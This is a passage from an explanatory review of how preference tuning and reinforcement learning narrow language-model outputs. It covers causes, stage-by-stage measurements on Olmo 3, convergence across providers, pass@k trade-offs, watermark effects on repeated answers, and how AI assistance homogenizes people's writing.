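| Expected-return training | The likelier one pulls ahead, and luck can decide a close race | Less influence for common answers during training |
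| Taste for familiar text | The more familiar one earns a higher reward | Less biased judgments, even with the same objective |

GX-Chen and colleagues ran an experiment that tests all three explanations, though they designed it to illustrate the first. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write either 1 or 2 and gave both numbers the same reward. In all but one of the runs with ordinary training, the model ended up writing only one of the two. No rater was involved, so collapse doesn't require raters who prefer the familiar. Most runs settled on 1, which was more likely at the start, but not all did. The optimum would have kept 1 ahead, so it can't explain the exceptions, but a feedback loop that amplifies early luck can. With MARA, many runs ended near an even split, so correcting the target was often enough to overcome the loop.

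The causes can also compound. Raters' taste may create a small gap between two equally good answers, a low β then magnifies it, and the feedback during training widens it. How much each cause contributes in a commercial chatbot depends on the judgments and the β its developer used.

*ECHO* (2026) identifies another cause, in methods that learn by ranking pairs of answers. The loss depends on the difference between the preferred and rejected answers, so a change that affects both equally almost cancels out. In models from 17 families, training shifted the network's internal activity in this way. Once the shift was large enough to lift one token above those the base model would have chosen, the model's vocabulary collapsed. The usual check didn't reveal the collapse, because the models still ranked new pairs well. Across runs, models that ranked pairs better tended to get worse ratings from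 an outside judge. Penalizing the shared shift prevented the collapse in training runs up to three times the normal length.

Some of the narrowing occurs before anyone collects preferences. Developers usually first train a base model on example answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues used embeddings to measure the diversity of a 70-billion-parameter model's poems at each stage of training. The score fell from 45.4% for the base model to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after DPO. When they prompted the model for several poems with their probabilities, the score stayed around 30% after both stages.

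The first stage, fine-tuning on examples, affects other models differently. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study in which this stage preserved diversity and DPO reduced it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that fine-tuning on examples can raise diversity that is too low or reduce diversity that is too high, depending on the model and the data.

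The examples themselves can be repetitive. According to *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, Hamilton and Mimno traced one open model's tendency to write stories about a man called Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in the data for its later training. A better objective or fairer raters would do little about a tendency learned from examples, but changing how the model learns from them may do more. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) anchored this later training to annotations of the training texts, and a GPT-5.4 judge rated the resulting stories as substantially more diverse than those of a conventionally fine-tuned model at every temperature tested.

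## How narrow tuned models are, and when that is a loss

To find out which stage of training narrows a model, one has to compare versions saved between the stages, and developers rarely release them. The open Olmo 3 models are an exception. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) compared 13 versions with 7 billion parameters each. All of them came from the same base model, by three routes:

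- Think learned to reason before answering. It imitated 2.3 million examples written by two other models, then went through DPO and a round of reinforcement learning that rewarded answers a program could check.
- Instruct learned to answer directly. It started from the Think model as it stood after the first stage, imitated 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, and then had its own DPO and reinforcement learning.
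- RL-Zero skipped the examples and DPO and went straight to reinforcement learning.

The team collected 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks, including summaries, mathematics, stories and contested questions, and measured the average embedding distance between answers. The table shows how much of the base model's diversity remained after each stage.

| | Fine-tuning on examples | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
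|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | 93% |

Measured against the base model, fine-tuning on examples reduced diversity more than DPO did on both routes. Karouzos and colleagues nevertheless describe Instruct as collapsing at DPO, and the order of training explains why. Instruct started from the Think version that had only 38% of the base model's diversity left. Fine-tuning on broader examples raised this to 62%, and DPO then cut it to 39%. DPO reduced diversity most in tasks such as news summaries. On one set of articles, the distance was 0.279 for the base model, 0.223 after Instruct's fine-tuning and 0.075 after DPO.

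A fine-tuned model's output is probably about as varied as the examples it was trained on. Two teachers produce a narrow range of answers, so a model trained to imitate them had little variety left for DPO to remove. The comparison can't confirm this, because the two sets of examples also differed in content and format, and all the models belong to one family.

RL-Zero kept nearly all its variety but was much less reliable than Think. Its versions solved 50% to 61% of school mathematics problems on the first attempt, compared with 93% for Think.

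Some of the lost variety was only among wrong answers. On six tasks with checkable answers, the team measured how much of the drop in variety remained when they counted only correct answers. The share was 83% for instructions with exact requirements, 57% to 64% for mathematics, 38% for one set of programming problems and less than 10% for another.

Tuning also narrowed story writing, where there are no wrong answers to remove. Among 16 stories written for the same prompt, the effective number of different ones fell from 6.9 to 2.6 on both the Think and Instruct routes. Yet a judge model preferred the tuned models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. On the Think route, a length-corrected version of distinct-n, which measures variety in wording, rose from 0.23 to 0.80, so the tuned model's stories were more alike, though their wording was more varied.

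### Turning up the temperature

Raising the temperature doesn't restore the variety that tuning removed. In the earlier example, 60% of raters preferred wording A, and tuning at β = 0.1 made the model write it 98.3% of the time. A temperature of 2 would lower that only to 88%. Getting back to 60% would take a temperature of 10, which would make most other word choices close to random.

Jiang and colleagues tried a temperature of 2 with min-p as a safeguard, and 61.2% of answer pairs still had a similarity above 0.8. Karouzos and colleagues kept the temperature at 0.6 throughout their own main comparison, but they cite a 2025 study by Verine and colleagues that also found that temperature could not recover the lost diversity.

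The paper tested whether Think's answers vary so little because it reasons first. Making it answer directly lowered accuracy by up to 32 points and hardly changed the variety of its answers on most tasks. The paper reports no recovery of variety on any task, but its detailed results show that the distance between summaries roughly doubled. The quality of the summaries also fell sharply, so bad summaries may account for much of the added variety.

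### Similar answers from different companies

Tuned models also resemble one another. Jiang and colleagues collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to 100 open-ended prompts based on real conversations, at a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.9. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same prompt had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. DeepSeek-V3, from a Chinese company, and GPT-4o, from an American one, reached 0.81. When asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two versions of Qwen gave the same motto for a self-help page, "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

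For each prompt, Jiang's team also took the 50 most similar answers and counted how many models had written them. The average was about eight. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the count would be one if each model's answers were unlike the others', and about 22 if the models were indistinguishable. Nobody knows what the count would be for 25 people.

Schaeffer's team repeated the within-model measurement on 15 newer models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, using metaphors on 12 topics. The average similarity was 0.805, so newer releases had not become more varied by this measure. But as an earlier section explained, answers with different ideas already score about 0.7, so 0.805 is less striking than it looks.

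They also labeled the metaphors about time from 43 of the models in the original study. A river appeared in 90.2% of the answers, and weaving, which the original paper had presented as a second cluster, appeared in 3.3%. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics, so the best-known example of convergence is more extreme than the typical case.

Answers from different providers' models may be growing more alike. In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) compared 68 models from 12 providers, released between March 2023 and July 2026. The average embedding distance between different providers' answers fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40 on prompts asking for unusual uses of everyday objects, and from about 0.34 to just above 0.32 on Jiang's 100 prompts. To check that the trend didn't depend on a few models, Patel and colleagues recalculated it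 1,000 times with different models representing each family, and it was downward every time.

The decline on Jiang's prompts is small, and each model answered each prompt only once. The decline fits what Qiu and colleagues found in five families of open models, where embeddings moved closer together while the models moved apart on most measures of wording and form. Models from different companies therefore seem to be slowly converging in what they say, but not in how they write.

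### Habits that readers notice

A model's style often identifies it better than its ideas do. In Qiu's comparison of 18 models, two answers by the same model differed in length by 486 characters on average, and answers by two different models by 1,511. The distance in the use of headings was 0.080 within a model and 0.404 between models, and for stock openings such as "Sure!" it was 0.068 and 0.324. In the two training processes that Qiu's team followed stage by stage, such habits appeared during fine-tuning on examples, and preference optimization then changed some of them.

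Favored words and sentence patterns are easier to spot across many answers than in one. Earlier sections mentioned "quietly" and the many stories about a man called Elias. The Qwen motto also has a recognizable pattern, with one command before the colon and three after it. A human writer could produce any one of these, but when they recur, they look like a habit.

Habits and watermarks both leave a statistical pattern in word choice, but a habit comes from the model's weights and favors the same words whoever runs the model. Anyone can find a habit by reading enough answers, and a user can often suppress it, for example by asking for plain paragraphs without headings. A watermark depends on a secret key. With a randomness-replacing watermark such as SynthID-Text, the key makes "quietly" more likely after some phrases and less likely after others. Over many different phrases, the word appears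 roughly as often as usual, so a reader without the key won't see that any word is favored.

A motto made of commands also differs from a watermark as evidence of a text's source. A detector with the watermark's key can calculate how often unmarked text would score as high by chance. There is no such calculation for the motto, which could come from another company's model or from a person who likes that style.

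### Losing the other side of an argument

A model that usually recommends recipes with meat does little harm if it switches as soon as a user says she is vegan. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) therefore separate two effects. Default collapse means that a model nearly always expresses one perspective when the prompt doesn't specify one. Steerability loss means that it also becomes worse at expressing other perspectives on request.

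The team used questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable options that reflect opposite ends of one of six cultural values. For example, a question might ask whether to accept a job abroad, which puts personal freedom first, or stay near one's parents, which puts family first. They trained separate copies of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 toward each end of each value, for 12 runs per model. They left every question about work and family out of training, along with a third of the others, to test whether the effects carried over to new topics.

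Models fine-tuned on examples chose the trained side on nearly all of the new questions well before they had gone through the training data once. As training continued, they also got worse at following an instruction to take the opposite side. When an instruction failed, the model chose the trained option regardless of which side the prompt requested. DPO on GPT-4.1 mini and reinforcement learning from preferences on Llama 3.1 also had both effects, and a weaker penalty for moving away from the original model made models harder to steer with instructions.

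A model might fail in this way because it refuses the instruction or because it can no longer identify which option fits. To tell these apart, Dierking and colleagues asked the models to identify the option that expressed a given value. The models got this wrong on most of the questions where steering failed, so refusal explained only a small part of the loss. Further training on identification alone restored much of the ability to take either side and left the default mostly unchanged. A developer could therefore keep a preferred default without giving up the alternatives.

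The researchers deliberately made the training one-sided, and they say it isn't meant to represent commercial models, which learn from many goals at once. The damage appeared earlier in multiple-choice tests than in free writing. Some versions that no longer picked the opposing option could still argue for it in their own words, although more training weakened that ability too. The experiment shows that tuning can remove more than a model's default behavior, but it doesn't measure how much current chatbots have lost.

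### Models that vary too much

Narrowing is not the only possible error. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* compares how often two answers from a model match with how often two answers from people do. With *q* for the model's distribution and *p* for the human one, the collision ratio is

$$R = \frac{\sum_y q(y)^2}{\sum_y p(y)^2}$$

A ratio above 1 means the model is too narrow, and one below 1 means it is too varied. If people's favorite fruits follow the earlier distribution, two of them agree 47.5% of the time. A model that always answers "mango" has a ratio of 2.1, and one that names all four fruits equally often has a ratio of 0.53.

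The study tested four small instruction-tuned models, two Gemma and two Qwen, on three large opinion surveys. Each prompt described a demographic group and asked the model to choose an answer as a member of it. Three models were too narrow on every survey, with median ratios from 1.61 to 2.92. The fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, started closest to the human level.

For programming, the study compared the structure of the models' Python programs with that of programs people had submitted to coding contests. Both Gemma models' programs were too uniform and both Qwen models' programs were too varied, with median ratios ranging from 0.74 to 1.64. Some of the extra variety in the Qwen programs may have come from programs that didn't work, since the models' programs only had to be valid Python, while the human programs had all passed the contests' tests.

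Fine-tuning on human answers moved the models toward the human level, whether they started above or below it. With more than about 3,000 survey examples, the median ratio stayed within 10% of 1 for every model on every survey. Fine-tuning on fewer examples could move a model further from the human level. Qwen3.5-2B's ratio rose to 2.22 on one survey before falling back toward 1.

The paper also proves why this should work. If training brings the model's distribution close to the human one, the chance of a match has to follow, because

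$$\Big|\sum_y p(y)^2 - \sum_y q(y)^2\Big| \le \sqrt{\text{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}$$

where the divergence uses natural logarithms. The reverse doesn't hold. A model that names banana 65% of the time and mango 20% has a ratio of exactly 1, although it has the two favorites the wrong way round.

These results are consistent with the large drop in Olmo 3, since the Think model was trained to imitate two other models, while the survey models were trained to imitate thousands of people. They show that fine-tuning doesn't always narrow a model. Using this method to counter narrowing requires a suitable set of human answers, which exists for surveys and coding contests but not for most of what people ask a chatbot.

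### One long answer in place of several

*From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (Lake, Choi and Durrett, 2024) makes the best argument that narrowing is mostly harmless. It distinguishes two ways a model can represent a range of views: giving different views in different answers (distributional pluralism), or putting the reasonable views together in one answer (Overton pluralism). According to the paper, tuning replaces the first with the second and removes useless answers.

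One comparison of the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B used 434 short questions about controversial topics and 50 broader requests for information or advice, with five answers per question. On the controversial questions, the overlap in vocabulary between answers to the same question was 0.17 for the base model and 0.36 for the chat model. But the chat model's answers were also 11 times as long, and GPT-4 rated their helpfulness at 4.78 out of 5, compared with 2.21 for the base model.

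To see what the chat model had lost, Lake and colleagues had GPT-4 judge how much of the content in the base model's answers each chat answer covered. When a chat answer covered little of a base model's answer, that base answer usually had a low helpfulness rating. They conclude that the chat model lost little of value. But the test rated whole answers, so it could miss a good idea in a poor answer.

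GPT-4 also classified the answers to controversial questions as yes, no or both. Most of the base model's answers took one side, while the chat model presented both sides much more often.

If someone asks whether a town should close its center to cars, a base model might argue for it in three answers out of five and against it in the other two. A tuned model might give both cases every time. That is better for someone who asks only once, because a single answer from the base model would give only one side. But the tuned model's answers no longer indicate which view is more common, and none of them argues wholeheartedly for one side. A student preparing for a debate would have to ask for a one-sided case, and would depend on the model being able to make it.

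Presenting both sides isn't always an improvement, either. One question in the study was whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's Ark, and a plain "no" seems a better answer than a balanced one.

The argument fails for a poem about time. If five poems from a base model compared time to a river, a thief, a glacier, a candle and a train, a longer poem that used all five comparisons would not replace any of them. A model could write five separate poems, but it normally does so only when the user asks for several. Lake's team didn't test poems, and they left out requests to write or rewrite documents because their way of judging answers didn't suit such tasks.

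Karouzos and colleagues conclude that narrowing is partly benign and partly harmful, in proportions that depend on the task. Their results for stories support this. A judge nearly always preferred the tuned model, so it is probably the better choice for a reader who wants one story, but its stories vary much less, which is a loss for a reader who wants several to choose from.

### When narrowing is a loss

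Narrowing is a loss to a user when several answers would have been acceptable, the user would have preferred one that the model now rarely gives, and a different prompt doesn't bring it back. It isn't a loss for a sum, because only one answer is acceptable. It usually isn't a loss for the question about cars either, since a full answer contains what the user wanted. For poems, stories and personal advice, whether it is a loss depends mostly on whether a different prompt can bring back the answer the user would have preferred.

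Karouzos and colleagues say that the collapse "cannot be addressed at inference time alone", meaning while the model is in use. Their experiments don't establish this, because they didn't include prompts that ask for variety. The earlier results on asking for a list of answers with probabilities are evidence against it.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested five simpler rewordings on their 12 metaphor topics. One told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery, and another told it to work out what most models would write and then do something else. Each of the five beat the plain prompt in about 80% to 92% of comparisons based on embeddings. Under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that could be classified. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to about 4, which could have been chance, and the share of answers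 that fitted no clear idea roughly doubled.

A user who already knows what she wants can ask for it. A glacier turned up unprompted in 22 of the 750 metaphors about time, so asking for one would very probably work. Lake and colleagues found that examples and hints in the prompt could make a base model write much like a tuned one, which suggests that tuning selects from what the base model could already do. They didn't test whether a prompt can undo that selection, and the experiments on cultural values show that such a prompt can fail if the training is strong enough.

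A user who has never thought of the glacier still can't ask for it. Schaeffer's team points out that providers could add instructions for variety themselves. The team didn't measure the quality of the answers, so we don't know whether they would be as good.

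## What similar answers cost when many are drawn

Many people and programs draw several answers to the same prompt and use the whole set. A programmer, for example, can let a model attempt a bug fix ten times and keep a version that passes the tests. If each attempt succeeds 30% of the time and the attempts are independent, the probability that all ten fail is $0.7^{10}$, or 2.8%, so at least one succeeds 97% of the time. If all ten are identical, they succeed or fail together, and the chance stays at 30%. Three independent attempts and seven copies of them would give 66%.

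| Use | What happens to the answers | If all are identical |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated attempts | A program checks each one, and one success is enough | No better than one attempt |
| Best-of-*n* selection | A person or a reward model picks the best of *n* | Nothing to choose from |
| Majority voting | The most common final answer wins | Always a unanimous vote |
| Brainstorming | Someone reads them all for ideas | One idea |
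| Simulated survey | Each answer stands for one respondent | One opinion, counted many times |
| Team of model copies | The copies check one another's work | All make the same mistake |

### Choosing, voting and counting

For best-of-*n* selection, an earlier section put the average gain over a single answer at $\sigma m_n$, where σ is the spread of the ratings and $m_n$ is 1.03 for four independent draws. If every pair of ratings has a correlation of ρ, the gain shrinks to

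$$\sigma\, m_n \sqrt{1-\rho}$$

A correlation of 0.75 halves it, so four such answers are worth slightly less than two independent ones.

Majority voting helps when the correct answer is the most likely one. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model gives the correct one 60% of the time. The majority of eleven independent answers is then correct 75% of the time, while eleven copies of one answer are correct 60% of the time. If the model is correct only 40% of the time, the majority of eleven independent answers is correct 25% of the time, which is worse than a single answer. A model narrowed toward its most likely answer already does part of what voting does, so it loses less here than in the other uses. But the user can no longer tell from a close vote, such as six to five, that the model is unsure, because eleven copies always agree.

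In brainstorming, the expected number of different ideas among *k* answers is $\sum_i [1-(1-p_i)^k]$, where $p_i$ is the probability of idea *i*. With the fruit probabilities given earlier, ten requests produce an average of 2.9 different fruits. At a temperature of 0.5, the average is 1.8.

Simulated surveys become less precise when their answers are similar. If each pair of answers has a correlation of ρ, *n* answers estimate an average only as precisely as $n/(1+(n-1)\rho)$ independent ones. For example, 1,000 simulated respondents with a correlation of 0.1 give about as precise an estimate as ten independent ones.

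### Better at one attempt, worse at a hundred

The standard measure for repeated attempts is pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts solves a problem, averaged over a set of problems. If one attempt solves problem *x* with probability $p(x)$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = \text{average over } x \text{ of } \big[1-(1-p(x))^k\big]$$

Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. To estimate pass@*k*, researchers draw *n* answers, count the *c* correct ones and compute $1-\binom{n-c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$, the share of all selections of *k* answers from the *n* that include at least one correct answer.

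Training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@100 if it makes a model more reliable on some problems and nearly hopeless on others. Here is an invented example with equal numbers of easier and harder problems:

| | Easier problems, one attempt | Harder problems, one attempt | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 3% | 11.5% | 58% | 98% |
| After training | 60% | 0.1% | 30% | 50% | 55% |

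Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program gives a correct answer a reward of 1 and a wrong answer 0, without using anyone's preferences. In mathematics, programming and questions about images, the trained models did better with one attempt, but their base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, saw the same reversal on several mathematics tests. Both teams used GRPO for the results below.

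| | Model | Test | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yue and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Omni-MATH | 10.2% → 28.3% | 69.1% → 63.9% |
| Yue and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | MATH-500 | 34.5% → 76.3% | 96.2% → 95.4% |
| Chen and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH-500 | 64.5% → 77.5% | 96.2% → 93.0% |
| Chen and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | AIME 2025 | 7.4% → 10.8% | 53.3% → 46.7% |

In the first three rows, the losses are much smaller than the gains. On AIME 2025, a school competition, the loss is larger than the gain, but it amounts to only two of the 30 problems. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the base models' success. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the correct answers to the hardest problems in one set, and found at least one valid argument for 24 of the 25 problems that the base model had solved.

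### Does the training add anything new?

Yue and colleagues conclude that this training makes a model quicker to find solutions it could already reach but adds no new ones. On the 2024 competition, the base model solved 23 of 30 problems at least once. The trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. Raising the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's helped only slightly. But a model trained on a stronger model's written solutions beat the base model at every number of attempts.

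Chen and colleagues object that a net decline can hide gains. They found that training made the model able to solve some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, though it stopped solving a larger number that the base model had solved. When they trained only on problems with no correct answer among eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on two difficult tests. This is good evidence that the training can help a user solve more problems with 256 attempts. It can't show that the solutions were new to the model, because a solution with a probability of one in a thousand will not appear in 256 attempts 77% of the time.

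They attribute the decline to overtraining. A problem that the model solves once in eight attempts already has a pass@256 of nearly 100%, so further training on it can only make the answers more alike. Between the fifth and the twentieth pass through the training problems, average pass@1 on two tests rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. The 2025 results fit this explanation. On Omni-MATH, pass@1 rose by 3.2 points over the last 300 of 450 training steps, while pass@256 fell by 4.4 points.

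*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) explains how a model can stop producing a rare correct solution during training. If training draws eight attempts per problem, a solution with a 1% chance of appearing in each attempt is missing from 92% of the groups, and one with a 5% chance is missing from 66%. When every answer in a group is wrong, GRPO has no difference in reward to learn from, so nothing pushes the model toward the solution it missed. Meanwhile, training on other problems makes the model more certain in general, and it may stop producing the rare solution before that solution has ever been rewarded.

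The two papers recommend nearly opposite remedies. Chen and colleagues concentrate training on problems with few or no correct attempts. Zhou holds the model close to its base version on problems where the base model found no correct answer in eight attempts, and trains normally on the rest. Each reports better results over many attempts than ordinary GRPO, so treating every problem alike probably does avoidable damage. Chen's method kept pass@256 at or above the base model's level on all four tests, but was less accurate than GRPO on the first attempt, scoring 75.6% on MATH-500 compared with 77.5%.

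These experiments used models of modest size and at most several thousand training problems, so they don't establish a limit on what models can learn from much larger training runs.

### The same correct answer every time

A model can also keep solving a problem after losing all but one way of solving it, and pass@*k* doesn't measure that loss. d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, built a benchmark of problems with several correct solutions, such as coloring the points of a network so that no two connected points share a color. A program checks each answer and identifies which solution it is. In 14 of 15 comparisons, training Qwen2.5-3B on checkable rewards made two of its correct answers more likely to be the same. The model solved 73 of 128 programming problems in more than one way before training, and 22 after one version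 of the training.

The team also tested seven commercial and open models released in 2026. The effective number of correct solutions per problem ranged from 1.17 for Claude Opus 5 to 1.47 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. GPT-5.6 Sol answered some problems 512 times each, and on the hardest coloring problems it found an average of 1.7 solutions. The comparison can't show how much of the low variety came from training on checkable rewards, because it didn't include versions of the same models from before that training. Some of the missing variety may also be trivial, since part of the difference between training methods on the programming problems disappeared when the team counted the two members of a factor pair as one solution.

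A second solution becomes useful when something rules out the first. The researchers tested this by withdrawing an option, such as one color in a coloring problem, after a model had answered. They compared ordinary training with a method that stores one example of each correct solution the model finds and trains the model on each equally often. With four correct colorings, the model trained this way was 20 percentage points more likely than the ordinarily trained model to have one that still worked.

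Some causes of narrowing in preference tuning don't apply here. There are no raters to favor familiar text, and correct answers all earn the same reward, so there are no small reward differences between them for a low β to magnify. The feedback loop that Sinha and colleagues described still applies, because the most likely correct answer gets the most reinforcement. The reward also does nothing to bring back a lost solution. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, prove that once a model gives only correct answers, every way of dividing the probability among them scores the same. When Yue and colleagues added a small KL penalty, which should help preserve the original mix, pass@1 hardly changed and pass@128 was much lower.

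Raising the temperature can make a model less accurate on a single attempt but more likely to solve a problem in several attempts. With its explicit reasoning switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol was correct on 62.1% of attempts at a temperature of 0 and 55.9% at 2, while the share of problems it solved at least once in eight attempts rose from 65.6% to 79.4%. But raising the temperature failed with Kimi K3, whose accuracy fell from 97% to 21% between temperatures of 1 and 1.5, largely because most of its answers hit the length limit.

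Mixing models looks more dependable for teams of copies. d'Aliberti and colleagues compared eight answers from one model with four from each of two models. For all 21 pairs of models, the mixed set contained more distinct solutions than the average of the two single-model sets, though the gain was only 0.12 to 0.27 solutions per problem. In ten pairs, the mixed set contained more than either single-model set. The experiment didn't have models check each other's work, but models that settle on different solutions may also be less likely to share a mistake.

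### What a watermark adds

A watermark can produce identical answers even if the model's own distribution is varied. With the plain Gumbel method, one key and one prompt always give the same text, so a model that would solve a problem 30% of the time solves it on all ten attempts or on none. Verma and colleagues encountered this when they tried to use best-of-*n* selection to undo the harm that watermarks did to safety and truthfulness. Selection didn't help until they changed the method to draw each token at random according to its keyed score, instead of always taking the highest-scoring token. If a softmax converts the scores to probabilities, the earlier fruit example would give banana about 45% of the time, papaya 23%, mango 22% and coconut 11%, while the plain method always gives banana.

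This change removes the guarantee that each token's probability stays exactly the same when averaged over keys, but it allows selection to make up for the harm, as it did with green lists. Detection became only slightly less reliable. For Llama 3.1 8B, the detector missed 3.3% of marked texts when the team chose between two answers and 2.5% without selection.

SynthID-Text, the basis of Claude's watermark, leaves some randomness in each draw, which gives long answers many more chances to diverge than one-word answers. Suppose a researcher simulates 1,000 survey respondents, the model is evenly split between yes and no for each of them, and every prompt ends with the same few tokens. By the earlier calculation for an even choice, the published method with 30 rounds makes at least 89% of pairs agree. That is a correlation of at least 0.78, so the 1,000 answers give about as much information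 as 1.3 independent ones. The average over many keys would still be 50% yes, but a researcher whose provider uses one key would probably see a large majority for one side. Placing a different code number directly before each answer should remove most of this effect, because the watermark's effect on each token depends on the key and the few tokens before it.

Anthropic hasn't published its sampling settings for Claude, so we don't know whether Claude's answers behave this way. As of early December 2026, no one seems to have published a measurement of the effect on repeated answers.

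### When people read only one answer

Most people who ask a chatbot a question read one answer. For them, an increase in accuracy from 10% to 28% is a large improvement, and a loss that appears only after dozens of attempts doesn't affect them. This is a good reason to accept a narrower range of answers in ordinary conversation, and it mostly applies to majority voting too.

The argument for accepting similar answers is weaker when software draws many answers and shows only the best, because the quality of the one shown then depends on how varied the whole set is. The argument doesn't apply to simulated surveys, where no single answer matters by itself, or to brainstorming, where people want more than one answer.

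The defense also fails for very hard problems with a reliable checker, such as finding a proof that a computer can verify. If a model has a 1% chance of success per attempt, 256 independent attempts succeed at least once 92% of the time. Someone who can run that many attempts should choose a model by its pass@256, the chance that at least one of 256 attempts succeeds, even if another model is more accurate on the first try.

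## What AI assistance does to people's writing and its readers

A writer who asks a chatbot for an idea usually gets a usable one, but can't tell that other writers got something similar without comparing the finished texts. Doshi and Hauser (2024) made that comparison in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, and were the first to show clearly that AI can make stories both better and more alike.

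In the experiment, 293 people in the UK each wrote an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults about an adventure at sea, in the jungle or on another planet. They were randomly assigned to three groups: 95 wrote alone, 100 could request one three-sentence idea from GPT-4, and 98 could request up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing which writers had access to AI. The table shows how the stories from the two groups with AI access differed from those of people who wrote alone.

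| | One idea available | Five ideas available |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | +5.4% | +8.1% |
| Usefulness | +3.7% | +9.0% |
| Similarity to the rest of the group | +0.87 points | +0.72 points |

"Usefulness" here meant that a story suited its audience and could become a published book. The similarity score, on a scale from 0 to 100, compares each story's embedding with the average embedding of the other stories in its group. Access to AI raised the score by less than one point, which is 9% to 11% of the 8.1-point range among the unaided stories. That range is a rough basis for comparison because it depends only on the two most extreme stories.

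The stories also became about 5% more similar to GPT-4's ideas, even though the software did not let writers copy and paste those ideas. Doshi and Hauser compare the result to a social dilemma, in which each writer does better by using the AI, but readers get a narrower choice of stories if everyone uses it.

### Whose style and whose opinion

AI suggestions can also make writing converge on one culture's style. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, had 118 Indian and American participants write about topics chosen to bring out cultural practices and values. A random subset received AI suggestions as they typed. The suggestions moved the Indian participants' writing toward Western patterns. They also raised the Americans' productivity more, so the Indian participants had to put in more effort for a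 similar benefit. This is probably because a suggestion saves less time when the writer has to correct it.

Assistance may change a writer's position as well. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had 100 Americans write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 to write without AI and 55 to a group that could use GPT-4o mini however they liked. Extensive use of the model was associated with a nearly 70% increase in essays that took neither side, which fits the tendency of tuned chatbots to present both sides of a question. Heavy users were also more likely to report that their essay was less creative and not in their own voice.

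The researchers gave some participants access to the model at random, but those participants chose how much to use it. More than half of them generated less than 40% of their text with the model, and 12 refused to use it for writing the essay. People without a firm opinion about money may be more willing to let the model write their essay, so the model may not have caused all of the extra neutrality.

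A second experiment in the same paper avoids this problem. It used 86 essays about self-driving cars that students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. An expert had commented on each draft, and the student had then revised it. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the same drafts and comments to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The students' revisions shifted the essays' embeddings slightly and in different directions, while the models' revisions shifted them further and all in much the same direction, toward a region that had contained no human essays.

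This happened even when the researchers asked only for grammar corrections. One student had argued that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars because "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". Claude Haiku's grammar edit removed "perhaps" and changed the reason to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", so the conclusion no longer followed.

### An average over 19 studies

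*Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) combined 61 measurements from 19 studies of people creating things with AI. Several measurements often came from the same study, so the paper used a three-level model, which separates variation within a study from variation between studies. It found a small but statistically significant loss of diversity that remained under different versions of the analysis.

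The conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous*, reports an effect of *d* = 0.334, or about a third of a standard deviation. If similarity scores follow a normal distribution, a randomly chosen AI-assisted work would be more typical of its group than a randomly chosen unaided work about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. This difference is too small to notice in a few texts but could matter across millions.

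Some of the 19 studies were quasi-experiments, which compare real groups that researchers did not assign at random. According to PsyPost's *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*, de Rooij and Biskjaer found the effect in those studies as well as in the laboratory. But we can't infer much about any one task from an average over such different tasks, and the average doesn't identify the cause.

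### Rewritten texts and trends over time

*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026) is a study of published writing that covers more than 880,000 texts. It analyzes trends and reports a rewriting experiment, and the two parts address different questions.

To measure the trends, the team collected Reddit stories, local news articles and abstracts of computer science preprints, mostly from January 2018 to November 2024. They scored each text's complexity by averaging five features, such as the variety of its vocabulary and the distance between grammatically linked words. They then calculated the variance of the scores for each month. A low variance means that the texts are about equally complex, whether simple or difficult.

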